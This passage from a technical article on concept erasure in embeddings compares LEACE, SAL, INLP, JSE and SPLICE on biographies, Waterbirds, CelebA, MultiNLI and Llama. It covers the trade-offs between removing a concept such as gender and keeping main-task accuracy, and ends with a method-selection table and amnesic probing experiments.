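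| κ | Weight on the gender difference g | Weight on the profession difference m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

A method can therefore avoid the tilt that Kumar and colleagues found in trained probes and still delete part of m.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters) measured the overlap on biographies, where the main task was to classify whether the person was a professor. It compared the covariance between embedding and profession before and after removing gender. At κ = 0.9, LEACE left 7% of the covariance vector's squared length, and SAL left 0.1%.

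These figures overstate the lost information, because a retrained head can amplify a weak signal if the noise is not too large. The removal does restrict which classifiers the head can implement. A head with weights v applied to Pz gives the same scores as a head with weights P^T v applied to z. If P meets the covariance condition, P^T v is orthogonal to Cov(z, y_p). After any complete linear removal, the head can therefore at best match the best linear classifier on the original embedding whose average score is equal for men and women.

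After complete linear removal, a linear profession classifier must give men and women the same average score, even if 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons. A classifier that scores surgeons higher and ignores gender would give men a higher average. To equalise the averages while still distinguishing professions, the classifier has to score men lower than women of the same profession, or separate the professions less sharply for one gender. He et al. prove more generally that when the labels correlate, no linear score on a guarded embedding can both distinguish the main-task classes on average and have an average that depends only on the main-task label. This is why LEACE, like INLP, can leave a classifier that uses the concept in reverse.

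In the simplest model, the removal shifts scores by a fixed amount for each group. The gap between the two majority groups is then multiplied by 1 − β, where β is the difference in how common the main-task class is between the two concept groups. For balanced labels, β equals 2κ − 1, so at κ = 0.8 the gap falls to 40% of its original size.

In their chest X-rays, a collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a chest tube and 11% of those without, which gives a β of 0.77. After LEACE removed the tube concept from the embeddings, the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Comparisons between an image with a tube and one without accounted for 73% of the loss, because collapsed lungs treated with a tube had become harder to detect than untreated ones. The AUC of a small neural network retrained on the same embeddings fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most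 of the information about the lung was still there, but no longer in a form that a linear classifier could use.

On the CelebA photographs, where most pairs of attributes correlate weakly, the losses were small. Even for the most strongly associated third of pairs (average β of 0.23), a linear classifier's AUC on comparisons across concept groups fell by only 0.03 to 0.04.

### When the choice of projection makes no difference

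The two-number example suggests that some differences between methods are superficial. Mean projection moved the man to (−1, 1) and LEACE moved him to (−0.4, 1.6). In both cases the second number exceeds the first by 2, as it did before the removal. This difference is the only information either output retains, so anyone who knows one output can calculate the other.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that a linear head can make the same predictions from either of two projections with the same kernel. If two embeddings have the same output under the first projection, they differ only by a vector in its kernel. The second projection has the same kernel, so it also gives them the same output. Each output of the first projection therefore corresponds to exactly one output of the second, and this correspondence F is linear and invertible. If the best head for the first projection has weights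 θ, a head with weights F^(−T) θ makes identical predictions from the second.

By their Theorem 2, if one retrains a linear head without regularisation and its loss has a unique minimum, all projections with the same kernel lead to the same predictions. For a two-valued concept, mean projection, SAL and LEACE all delete exactly the direction of Cov(z, y_p), so they are interchangeable in this setting. Deleting further directions cannot lower the retrained head's training loss, because it only restricts the head more. The unavoidable loss is therefore the loss from deleting this one direction.

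The choice of method still matters in two common situations. One is when the head stays frozen, because its weights cannot adapt to the new coordinates. In the example, a frozen head that uses only the second number would receive 1 after mean projection and 1.6 after LEACE, compared with 3 before. The other is when the head is trained with regularisation, which discourages the large weights that a weak signal requires. On the professor task, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters found that the differences between methods shrank as they weakened the regularisation, and eventually could not be distinguished from zero.

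The requirement of a unique minimum also excludes some practical cases. If a linear head can classify every training example correctly, unregularised logistic regression has no minimum, because scaling up that head's weights always lowers the loss. Training then tends towards the max-margin classifier, which depends on distances and therefore on the range of the projection.

Both situations appear when Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters remove gender from the full set of biographies, with all 28 professions.

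| Head | No removal | After SAL | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 81.3% | 78.4% | 81.1% |
| Retrained | 81.6% | 81.5% | 81.6% |

With the frozen head, SAL lowers accuracy by about three points and LEACE by almost nothing. Retraining the head removes this difference, even though the retrained head was regularised. Complete linear removal requires giving up almost no accuracy here, probably because the 28 professions as a whole correlate less strongly with gender than a single profession does in a deliberately skewed sample.

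The head usually stays frozen in language models, because retraining the output layer takes a lot of compute. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured how the odds of continuing with "he" instead of "she" depended on two scores for the profession: how male it is by stereotype and how male it is by definition, as with "waiter" and "waitress". They then removed the stereotype score. In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in that score multiplied the odds by 3.59 before the removal, by 0.85 after removal with LEACE, and by 0.80 after removal with SAL. The factor for the definitional score, which the removal should have left unchanged, fell from 15.71 to 12.14 with LEACE and to 5.90 with SAL. In Llama 3 8B, even LEACE lowered it from 19.02 to 7.68. A projection that also takes the main task into account when choosing its range, such as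 SPLICE, can do better when the head is frozen.

### The limit for fully independent predictions

Linear guardedness is a fairly weak requirement. One could instead require predictions to be statistically independent of gender, so that the classifier predicts "surgeon" for the same share of men and women. That requirement limits the accuracy of any method, linear or not.

Let the labels be balanced, and let q be the share of men, and hence also of women, whom the classifier labels as surgeons. Among men the true share is κ. If q differs from κ, the classifier must get at least |κ − q| of the men wrong, since each error changes the count of surgeons by at most one. Among women the true share is 1 − κ, so it must get at least |q − (1 − κ)| of them wrong. Whatever q is, the two error rates add up to at least κ − (1 − κ) = 2κ − 1. Men and women are equally numerous, so the overall error is at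 least half of that, κ − ½, and

accuracy ≤ 1.5 − κ.

This gives 70% at κ = 0.8 and 50% at κ = 1, where the labels are identical, so a prediction independent of one is independent of the other. The argument is a special case of a bound that Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Under this bound, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their true rates. If an embedding is independent of the concept, every prediction from it is too, so the bound also applies to full erasure.

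A classifier can reach the limit only by using gender. Take 100 men, of whom 80 are surgeons and 20 are nurses, and 100 women, of whom 20 are surgeons and 80 are nurses. To label 50 people in each group as surgeons with as few errors as possible, the classifier has to label 30 male surgeons as nurses and 30 female nurses as surgeons. It gets 140 of the 200 people right, and every error is in a majority group. As He and colleagues show, if gender and profession correlate and a prediction is independent of gender, the prediction either carries no information about profession or treats men and women of the same profession differently.

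The bound on accuracy is weaker when one concept group is small, because the classifier can then make most of its errors there. The overall error must be at least the smaller group's share times the difference in true rates between the groups. In the chest X-rays, 7.4% of the images show a tube and the difference is 77 percentage points, so independence rules out only accuracies above 94.3%. A classifier at this limit would still misclassify most images that show a tube.

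### Why linear guardedness allows higher accuracy

Linear guardedness equalises average scores, but a classifier's decisions depend on which side of a threshold each score falls on. We can see the difference in the earlier noise model by setting the noise to zero. At κ = 0.8, a complete linear removal then leaves only the coordinate z_m − 0.6 z_p.

| Group | Share of all people | Remaining coordinate |
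|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 40% | 0.4 |
| Male nurse | 10% | −1.6 |
| Female surgeon | 10% | 1.6 |
| Female nurse | 40% | −0.4 |

The coordinate averages zero among men, because their many small positive values cancel their few large negative ones. It also averages zero among women, so the embedding is linearly guarded. Yet the coordinate is positive for every surgeon and negative for every nurse. A head that uses its sign predicts profession with 100% accuracy, while predictions independent of gender could reach at most 70%. The head labels 80% of the men and 20% of the women as surgeons, so gender can be inferred from its predictions with 80% accuracy.

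This is consistent with the guarantee, which concerns loss rather than accuracy. A linear gender predictor that used the coordinate would be right about most people, but the male nurses and female surgeons lie four times as far out on the wrong side. A convex loss penalises those errors so heavily that they cancel the gain from the correct predictions. Belrose and colleagues list statistical parity as equivalent to linear guardedness, but for linear predictors this means equal average scores across groups, not equal shares of positive decisions.

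The output probabilities of a logistic regression with several classes can also reveal the removed concept to a second classifier that takes them as input, as Belrose and colleagues point out, citing Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell's 2023 work on log-linear guardedness. The step from scores to probabilities is non-linear, so the guarantee doesn't cover the two classifiers combined. An employer who needs equal hiring rates therefore can't rely on linear guardedness alone.

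Noise takes away much of this advantage. For the original noise model, the table compares the best accuracy after a complete linear removal with the limit for independent predictions.

| κ | After a complete linear removal, with noise | Limit for independent predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 96.1% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 90.6% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 80.2% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 66.0% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 51.6% | 51% |

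The middle column is the frozen head's accuracy from earlier. Retraining cannot improve on it, because only one coordinate remains and its sign is already the best available predictor of the profession. In a real embedding with hundreds of dimensions, other coordinates can also carry information about the profession, so the loss of accuracy can be much smaller.

The guarantee also holds only for the data used to calculate the projection. On CelebA, He and colleagues found that a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on those data, as the theory requires, but 0.54 to 0.55 on photographs of new people. On new data, the squared difference that remains between the group means grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. LEACE therefore needs many examples when the embedding is large.

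### Erasing non-linear information

A complete linear removal can leave almost all non-linear information intact. On the same CelebA embeddings, a neural network recovered the removed attribute with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.90. Several methods try to prevent this, and the 1.5 − κ limit applies directly to them because they aim to make the embeddings independent of the attribute.

An early approach maps the embeddings into a space of non-linear features and performs a linear removal there. The space is defined by a function called a kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a projection), and the protection depends on which function is chosen. In *Shielded Representations*, a non-linear classifier still recovered gender from word embeddings with 96.2% accuracy after kernelised erasure and 92.5% after RLACE.

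The method that *Shielded Representations* proposes lowered this figure to 69.9%. With f for the neural network that predicts the concept, it moves each embedding to

z − f(z) ∇f(z) / ‖∇f(z)‖²,

where ∇f(z) is the direction in which the network's score rises fastest. If f were linear, this would be the ordinary null space projection, so INLP is a special case. With a network, the direction differs from one embedding to the next. The steps repeat with new networks, as in INLP. An accuracy of 69.9% is far better than the alternatives but still well above chance, and the linear probe, at 56.6%, did no worse than after INLP.

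Saillenfest and Lemberger still use a single orthogonal projection but choose it by a stricter criterion. They minimise the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between two distributions. With the Gaussian function they use, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. The user sets how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of everything else, and they state that no setting is best for all purposes.

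*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) measures, in bits, how much information about the original embedding can survive when all information about the concept is removed. If the new embedding is independent of the concept A, its information about the original embedding X is at most H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. The theorem assumes finitely many possible embeddings, each belonging to only one concept group, as in a list of words labelled male or female. The embedding then determines the concept, so H(X|A) equals H(X) − H(A). For a balanced two-valued concept, H(A) is one bit.

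An embedding holds many bits, but a balanced main-task label is only one, and at κ = 1 it is the same bit that erasure removes. The same reasoning applied to the label alone shows that a fully erased embedding can hold at most 0.72 bits about the profession at κ = 0.8, and 0.47 at κ = 0.9. If some leakage is allowed, every bit of the original embedding kept beyond the limit for full erasure reveals at least one more bit about the concept. For some data, no erasure function reaches this limit, so even more of the embedding must be lost.

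Belrose and colleagues conjecture that stopping every non-linear classifier from recovering the concept, without damaging the embedding, is computationally infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data came about. An embedding could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form, which nobody could find or delete without that knowledge.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the concept gradually and measure at each stage how well a classifier can still predict it and how much useful information remains. Their method kept more useful information than its competitors at the same level of protection. It also worked better on embeddings from more capable models, which they attribute to a cleaner separation of features. A better encoder may thus reduce the losses that come from mixed features, but it cannot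 raise the 1.5 − κ limit, which depends only on how the two labels co-occur in the data.

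## Removing the concept while keeping the main task

The best method depends on why the concept is being removed. If a profession classifier only has to ignore gender, some methods isolate the gender features better than INLP or LEACE and do less damage. If gender has to be linearly unpredictable, some loss is unavoidable, but one can still choose a projection that suits a frozen head. If only the predictions matter, it may be better not to project.

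### Training the probe on balanced data

The simplest remedy is to remove the correlation from the probe's training data. One can drop majority examples at random until all four groups are the same size, or keep every example and weight each group inversely to its size. With weighting, a minority example counts nine times as much as a majority example at κ = 0.9. Either method needs data labeled for both the concept and the main task.

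The covariance formula from He and colleagues shows why this works. At κ = 0.5, the weight on the profession difference m is zero, which leaves only g, the average difference between men and women of the same profession. In the two-feature noise model, the difference in means between balanced groups points along (0, 1), whatever κ was in the original data. Projecting it out deletes the gender feature and leaves z_m unchanged. The frozen head keeps its 97.7% accuracy, compared with 66.0% when the difference in means is computed from unbalanced data at κ = 0.9.

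The same argument works for any embedding. If a head has weights v, projecting out g changes its score to

v · Pz = v · z − (g · z)(v · g)/(g · g).

The product v · g is the average difference between the scores of men and women in the same profession. For a clean classifier it is zero, so the projection doesn't change anyone's score. Apart from sampling error, this projection therefore passes the clean-classifier test by construction. If the head does use gender, the projection makes this difference zero, because Pg = 0.

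If gender affects the embeddings of surgeons and nurses differently, g is an average of two differences, and part of each remains after the projection. Projecting out both differences instead of their average solves this but removes a second dimension. If a head's scores don't depend on gender within either profession, this projection still doesn't change them.

However, gender remains predictable from the profession. In the noise model at κ = 0.9, the sign of z_m predicts gender with 0.977 × 0.9 + 0.023 × 0.1 = 88% accuracy after the projection. The method is therefore unsuitable for publishing embeddings that must not reveal gender. For the same reason, someone who runs several rounds should stop when the probe's accuracy reaches 50% on balanced data.

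Balancing doesn't help every kind of probe. In the earlier example with four embeddings, the max-margin probe gave profession and gender equal weight even though all four groups were the same size. The difference in means for the same four points is (0, 4), which has no profession component. Projecting it out leaves the surgeons at 1 and the nurses at −1. The difference in means, or a strongly regularised probe, is therefore safer than an SVM trained to separate the groups perfectly.

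### When the minority groups are small

Reweighting can't make up for a shortage of minority examples. With n examples, the reweighted difference in means is as precise as one from 4κ(1 − κ)n balanced examples. Dropping majority examples to balance the data is worse, since it leaves only 2(1 − κ)n. For 10,000 examples at κ = 0.9, reweighting gives the precision of 3,600 balanced examples, while dropping leaves 2,000.

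We can use the noise model to see how the shortage affects a large embedding. Suppose we add 766 dimensions of pure noise, with the same standard deviation of 0.5, for a total of 768. We then compute the reweighted difference in means from 10,000 examples and project it out. The table gives the approximate accuracy of the best linear gender probe on new, balanced data, and the share of a frozen head's reliance on gender that remains.

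| κ | Equivalent number of balanced examples | Gender accuracy afterwards | Remaining reliance on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 3,600 | 67% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 396 | 87% | 33% |

With unlimited data, gender accuracy would fall to 50% and the remaining reliance to zero. At κ = 0.99, each minority group has only 50 examples, so much of the estimated direction is noise and the projection misses part of the gender feature. The projection still does little damage to the main task, because the noise spreads over all 768 dimensions and hardly affects the profession feature.

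The problem would not show up in the training data, because the projection makes the reweighted group means exactly equal in that sample. So one has to train and test the final gender probe on examples that were not used to compute the projection.

### Fitting two probes together

Holstege and colleagues' joint subspace estimation (JSE) also uses both labels but doesn't balance the data before fitting its probes. It trains a gender probe and a profession probe together by minimising the sum of their losses. During training, it keeps their weight vectors at right angles by removing from the profession probe's weights any component along the gender probe's.

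The noise model shows why keeping the probes at a right angle helps. On correlated data, each probe would gain from tilting towards the other's feature. But if the gender probe tilts towards profession, the right angle forces the profession probe to tilt away from gender. The two features are equally noisy in this model, so the gain for one probe cancels the loss for the other, and the best pair is the clean one, (0, 1) and (1, 0). If one feature is noisier, the gain and loss no longer cancel exactly. In a least-squares version of the model at κ = 0.9, doubling the noise in the profession feature rotates the best pair by about three degrees.

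A real embedding usually represents each property in more than one direction, so JSE repeats the fit in two nested loops.

1. Fit the two probes together on a working copy of the embeddings.
2. If the profession probe's direction passes a test for main-task directions, project it out of the working copy and return to step 1.
3. Once no main-task direction passes, test the gender probe's direction.
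4. If it passes, add it to the list of concept directions. Project all the directions on the list out of the original embeddings, make a new working copy from the result and return to step 1.
5. If it fails, stop. Project the listed concept directions out of the original embeddings and train a new head.

The inner loop, steps 1 and 2, removes main-task features before the algorithm accepts a gender direction, so each accepted direction is orthogonal to the main-task directions found before it. If the concept occupies d_p dimensions and the main task d_m, the procedure needs at most about d_p × d_m fits. Each fit takes little compute because it trains only two linear classifiers.

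JSE counts a direction as a concept direction only if it predicts the concept better than always guessing the most frequent label, and better than it predicts the main task. INLP already uses the first condition. The second is new, and it stops JSE from deleting a feature merely because it correlates with the concept. In the noise model at κ = 0.9, z_m still predicts gender with 88% accuracy after the gender feature is gone, so INLP would delete z_m. JSE would stop, because z_m predicts profession with 97.7% accuracy. In practice, JSE compares cross-entropy losses rather than accuracies, takes their weighted average over the four groups, and uses t-tests to decide whether the differences are large enough.

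### How well joint estimation works

Holstege and colleagues compared JSE with INLP, RLACE and LEACE on four datasets. They had used three of these in their earlier experiments: the toy data (generated embeddings of 20 numbers), Waterbirds, and MultiNLI with exclamation marks as the concept. On the fourth, CelebA, the main task is to recognise blond hair and the concept is the person's sex. As before, they trained a new head after each removal and tested it on data without the correlation.

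When the labels in the training data were uncorrelated, the methods' worst-group accuracies differed by at most two percentage points on every dataset. The table shows the results at stronger correlations. For the toy data, ρ is the correlation between the two features themselves.

| Dataset | Correlation | No removal | INLP | RLACE | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy data | ρ = 0.5 | 80.8% | 55.5% | 67.7% | 64.6% | 81.5% |
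| Toy data | ρ = 0.9 | 68.4% | 47.1% | 52.3% | 51.0% | 80.3% |
| Waterbirds | κ = 0.7 | 83.6% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Waterbirds | κ = 0.9 | 72.4% | 71.8% | 57.4% | 61.1% | 87.8% |
| CelebA | κ = 0.7 | 76.0% | 73.6% | 72.6% | 72.9% | 80.0% |
| CelebA | κ = 0.9 | 55.3% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| MultiNLI | κ = 0.7 | 75.8% | 76.5% | 72.2% | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| MultiNLI | κ = 0.9 | 49.7% | 48.1% | 61.2% | 67.6% | 63.4% |

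On Waterbirds, JSE's worst-group accuracy was nearly the same at every correlation. At κ = 0.9, its average accuracy was 90.3% for the majority groups and 89.6% for the minority groups, so there is little sign that the classifier used the background in either direction. LEACE and RLACE gave lower worst-group accuracy than no removal. Both are designed to make the background linearly unpredictable, while the test measures whether the classifier ignores it, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean they malfunctioned.

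JSE was less successful on CelebA. At κ = 0.9, accuracy was 91.6% for the majority groups and 78.1% for the minority groups, a gap of 13.5 points, compared with almost 34 points without removal. The gap was 7 points when the training data had no correlation, so sex probably still influenced the predictions at κ = 0.9 after removal.

On MultiNLI at κ = 0.9, JSE had 91.1% accuracy on the majority groups and 68.7% on the minority groups, while LEACE had 68.7% and 91.0%. Their averages were nearly identical, at 79.9% and 79.8%. The classifier still relied on the exclamation marks after JSE, whereas after LEACE it treated them as evidence for the opposite label. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes the concept and the main task overlap in BERT's embeddings, which would make them hard for any linear method to separate.

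Because the true features of the toy data are known, Holstege and colleagues could check the removal more directly. They tried to reconstruct each feature from the embeddings after removal, again using test data without the correlation. JSE preserved the main-task feature, while the other methods removed at least part of it. JSE, INLP and RLACE removed the concept feature to a similar extent, but some of it remained after LEACE. This can happen in the noise model because a complete linear removal leaves the coordinate z_m − ρz_p, which no longer covaries with the gender label but still contains the gender feature.

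In the clean-classifier test on MultiNLI, only JSE preserved the classifier's performance. This is encouraging for someone who wants to remove a concept as a precaution, because JSE can leave a classifier unchanged if it finds no direction that belongs mainly to the concept.

### When the right angle is wrong

JSE assumes that the concept features and the main-task features lie in orthogonal subspaces, but nothing guarantees this. In the earlier example of overlapping features, the clean gender probe had weights (0, 1) and the clean profession probe had weights (0.8, −0.6). The two vectors are about 127 degrees apart, so no pair of probes at right angles can match both.

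Holstege and colleagues tested a milder violation on the toy data by setting the angle between the two label-determining directions to 75 degrees. JSE then found two orthogonal directions close to the true ones. It removed a small part of the main-task direction and left a small part of the concept direction, so it performed slightly worse, but still better than the other methods. Those methods lost part of the main-task direction even when the features did not correlate, because deleting one direction also deletes the part of any other direction that overlaps with it. At 75 degrees, the overlap is about 7% of a vector's squared length.

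Holstege and colleagues argue that the orthogonality assumption may matter less in a large embedding, where many directions contain information about each property. JSE can then look for orthogonal subspaces that predict the two labels well, even if the full sets of features are not orthogonal. But concept features outside the chosen subspace can remain. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* lists JSE among the methods that give up linear guardedness to keep more task information.

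JSE also needs enough data. On small toy datasets with a strong correlation, it found two orthogonal directions that fitted the training sample but not the process that generated it. INLP instead became worse with more data, because a larger sample makes it easier for a probe to detect that the main-task feature predicts the concept, and INLP can then remove more of that feature.

To reduce estimation noise and computing time, Holstege and colleagues first compressed the embeddings by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance. They kept 300 dimensions for the images and 100 for MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the results changed little when they swapped the two loops, or when they kept only the main-task subspace instead of deleting the concept subspace. They suggest keeping only the main-task subspace when it has far fewer dimensions than the concept subspace,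 because this leaves less to estimate.

### Preserving the covariance with the main task

JSE and balanced probes don't make gender linearly unpredictable on correlated data. For people who need that guarantee, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters developed SPLICE, which they renamed SPLINCE for the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. It extends LEACE with a second constraint. For centred embeddings, the projection P must satisfy

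P Cov(z, y_p) = 0 and P Cov(z, y_m) = Cov(z, y_m).

The first equation makes the concept linearly unpredictable, as in LEACE. The second keeps the covariance between the embedding and the main-task label exactly as it was. Among all linear maps that meet both constraints, SPLICE chooses the one that changes the embeddings least on average. Its formula is

P = W⁺ V (UᵀV)⁻¹ Uᵀ W.

The factors apply from right to left. First, W whitens the embedding, as in LEACE. The columns of U span all directions orthogonal to the whitened concept covariance, so Uᵀ discards that covariance. The columns of V span the subspace where the output should lie, which contains the whitened main-task covariance and every direction orthogonal to both covariances. The inverse in the middle ensures that anything already in this subspace stays unchanged, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. If the two covariances are already orthogonal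 after whitening, SPLICE and LEACE give the same projection.

The constraints are compatible only if the two covariances point in different directions. When κ = 1, the labels are identical, so the same vector would have to become zero and also stay unchanged. Close to that point, the constraints are compatible but can distort the embeddings severely. In the noise model, SPLICE maps an embedding to

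(z_m − ρz_p)/(1 − ρ²) × (1, ρ).

The table shows where this puts the average surgeon of each gender at κ = 0.9, compared with LEACE.

| Average embedding | Before | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 1) | (0.16, −0.05) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| Female surgeon | (1, −1) | (1.43, −0.47) | (5, 4) |

LEACE moves a male surgeon almost to the origin. SPLICE leaves him farther from it, but also puts a female surgeon five times as far along the profession coordinate as before. At κ = 0.99, it would put her 50 times as far. Both methods retain the same single coordinate, z_m − ρz_p, so a head that uses the sign of the profession coordinate is right 66.0% of the time after either one. SPLICE can only put the remaining information where an existing or regularised head makes better use of it, and can't recover information that the kernel has deleted.

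### SPLICE on biographies, toxic comments and Llama

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters compared SPLICE with LEACE and SAL on two classification tasks. In the first, a fine-tuned BERT model classified biographies by whether the person was a professor, and the concept was gender. In the second, a multilingual model called ME5 detected toxicity in English, German and French comments, and the concept was the language. For both tasks, they varied the correlation between the concept and the task label in the training data, then measured average and worst-group accuracy on test data without that correlation. After each projection, they trained a new logistic regression head with L2 regularisation and chose the regularisation strength on validation data.

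They expected SPLICE's advantage to grow with the correlation, because the covariances of strongly correlated labels tend to point in similar directions, so deleting one removes more of the other. SPLICE outperformed the other methods on the biographies, and they report that it improved fairness in a highly imbalanced setting. This result depends on the regularisation, because without it the three projections would normally lead to the same predictions. For someone who can retrain the head, weaker regularisation is therefore worth trying before a more complicated projection.

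The case for SPLICE is stronger when the head stays frozen. In the Llama experiment described earlier, the aim was to remove a profession's stereotypical gender while preserving its definitional gender. The table adds SPLICE to the results for Llama 2 7B and shows how much a one-unit increase in the definitional score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she".

| Projection | Effect of the definitional score | Relative to the original |
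|---|---|---|
| None | 15.71 | 1.00 |
| SAL | 5.90 | 0.38 |
| LEACE | 12.14 | 0.77 |
| SPLICE | 24.27 | 1.54 |

SPLICE was the only one of the three methods that did not weaken the definitional signal, but it raised the signal's effect by 54%. LEACE lowered the effect by 23%, so it stayed closer to the original model. This matters if the goal is to remove a stereotype and leave everything else unchanged.

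The noise model offers a possible explanation. Because gender and profession correlate, part of the embedding's covariance with profession comes from gender. SPLICE removes the covariance with gender but preserves the total covariance with profession, so profession's own effect has to increase. At κ = 0.9, the profession coordinate becomes 2.8 times as sensitive to profession when gender is held fixed. It also starts to depend on gender in the opposite direction. Stereotypical and definitional gender correlate too, so something similar may have happened in Llama.

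Preserving the covariance with the main-task label doesn't guarantee a low loss on the main task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters conjecture that the task-relevant information lies in the directions that covary with the label, but a classifier may also use differences in spread or combinations of features. SPLICE can also fail when applied to a language model's middle layers, because the later layers are non-linear and the two constraints no longer determine how the output changes. The distortion of individual embeddings may add to the problem, since later layers can receive inputs unlike any in training.

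### Changing the head or the data instead

If the only aim is a classifier that ignores gender, a projection may be unnecessary. One can instead retrain the head on balanced or reweighted data and leave the embeddings unchanged. In the noise model, gender then does not help predict profession, so the best linear head uses only z_m and has 97.7% accuracy in every group. A projection based on balanced data leads to the same predictions.

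Retraining also works better when minority groups are small. In the 768-dimensional version of the model, with 10,000 reweighted examples at κ = 0.99, a head based on the difference in means between professions still has about 95% accuracy on balanced data, and gender barely affects its predictions. The projection computed from the same examples left a frozen head with a third of its reliance on gender. Removal is harder because it has to find the exact direction to delete, while a head needs only one useful direction. As with the max-margin probes discussed earlier, if a head can separate the training data perfectly, reweighting loses its effect as training continues, so the head needs regularisation or early stopping.

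Holstege and colleagues compared JSE with three reweighting methods. Group-weighted training gives small groups more weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO) repeatedly shifts weight towards the group with the highest loss. Just train twice (JTT) trains a model, gives extra weight to the examples it misclassified, and trains again, so it doesn't need concept labels for the training examples. They describe JSE as the first concept-removal method that can compete with several such techniques on all their datasets. Since reweighting is simpler, someone who only wants good accuracy when the correlation disappears has reason to try it first. JSE has the advantage of identifying the directions it removes, which makes it useful for studying what the model has learned.

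Retraining the head leaves gender in the embeddings. This is harmless if nobody else uses them, but a new head trained on correlated data can start relying on gender again. Retraining also works only if the encoder has learned usable main-task features despite the correlation.

Counterfactual augmentation creates the missing examples by rewriting the inputs. Each biography of a male surgeon gets a copy about a woman with the same career, and vice versa. The labels no longer correlate in the enlarged dataset, even if κ was 1 in the original. The pairs also help with removal, because subtracting one embedding in a pair from the other cancels everything the rewrite didn't change. The average difference therefore estimates the direction in which gender itself moves the embedding. Unlike balancing, augmentation also breaks gender's correlations with unlabelled properties, such as a surgeon's specialty.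 But an incomplete rewrite leaves some gender features out of the average difference. Photographs are even harder to rewrite than text, and Holstege and colleagues call removing concepts from the training data difficult and costly.

Some requirements concern the predictions rather than the features. An employer may want the classifier to select the same share of men and women. The direct way is to set a separate cut-off on the head's score for each gender. In the noise model at κ = 0.9, cut-offs of about 0.93 for men and −0.93 for women label half of each group as surgeons. Accuracy is 60%, the limit for predictions independent of gender, so no projection that meets the requirement could do better. Separate cut-offs require knowing each person's gender at prediction time, and the law may forbid using that information. If the requirement is instead that the classifier recognise male and female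 surgeons equally often, the clean head already meets it in this model without losing accuracy.

One can also build such a requirement into the training of the whole model. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters point out that this takes more resources than a projection and cannot be done with a pretrained model's frozen embeddings. It is also unsuitable for experiments on an existing model, because it changes the model under study.

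### Choosing a method

It helps to estimate κ and check whether the classifier uses the concept before choosing an approach. If it doesn't, and nobody else will receive the embeddings, the best choice is to remove nothing. With balanced labels and a true κ of 0.9, a random sample of 400 examples with both labels estimates κ with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Labelling that many main-task examples is usually a small effort compared with running a destructive removal.

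The table assumes two-valued labels. "Both" means that the training data have concept labels and main-task labels.

| Goal | Labels available | κ | Head | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier ignores the concept | Both | Below 1, with enough minority examples | Retrained | Retrain the head on balanced data, without a projection |
| The classifier ignores the concept | Both | Below 1, with enough minority examples | Frozen | Project out the difference in means from balanced data |
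| The classifier ignores the concept, and the removed directions are of interest | Both | Moderate or high, with a large sample | Retrained | JSE |
| The classifier ignores the concept | Main task only | Unknown | Retrained | JTT, with a small sample labelled for both to check the result |
| The classifier ignores the concept | Both | At or very near 1 | Either | Collect minority examples or create them by rewriting |
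| No linear classifier can predict the concept | Concept only | Any, but the loss grows with κ | Retrained | LEACE |
| No linear classifier can predict the concept | Both | Below 1 | Frozen | Compare SPLICE with LEACE |
| No classifier of any kind can predict the concept | Concept, preferably both | Any, with accuracy limited to 1.5 − κ for balanced labels | Retrained | Non-linear erasure |
| Both concept groups have the same selection rate | Both, and the concept at prediction time | Any, with the same limit on accuracy | Frozen | A separate cut-off for each group |

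## Using removal to find out what a model relies on

Researchers also remove a concept to test whether a model uses it, since a probe shows only that the embeddings contain the information. Elazar and colleagues call this amnesic probing, and they treat a drop in main-task accuracy after the removal as evidence that the model used the concept.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the frozen model's embeddings. If it can't beat guessing the most frequent label, there is nothing to remove.
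2. Run INLP until a new probe does no better than that guess.
3. Pass the projected embeddings to the rest of the model, which stays frozen, and measure the main task again.
4. Compare the result with two controls.

The first control, described earlier, deletes the same number of random directions. The second restores the property by appending a short vector encoding its correct label to each projected embedding and retraining the output layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, INLP removed more than the property.

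Elazar and colleagues tested BERT on predicting words. In the experiment below, the input contains the word itself, so accuracy starts at about 94%.

| Property removed | Directions removed | After INLP | After random removal | After INLP, with labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |

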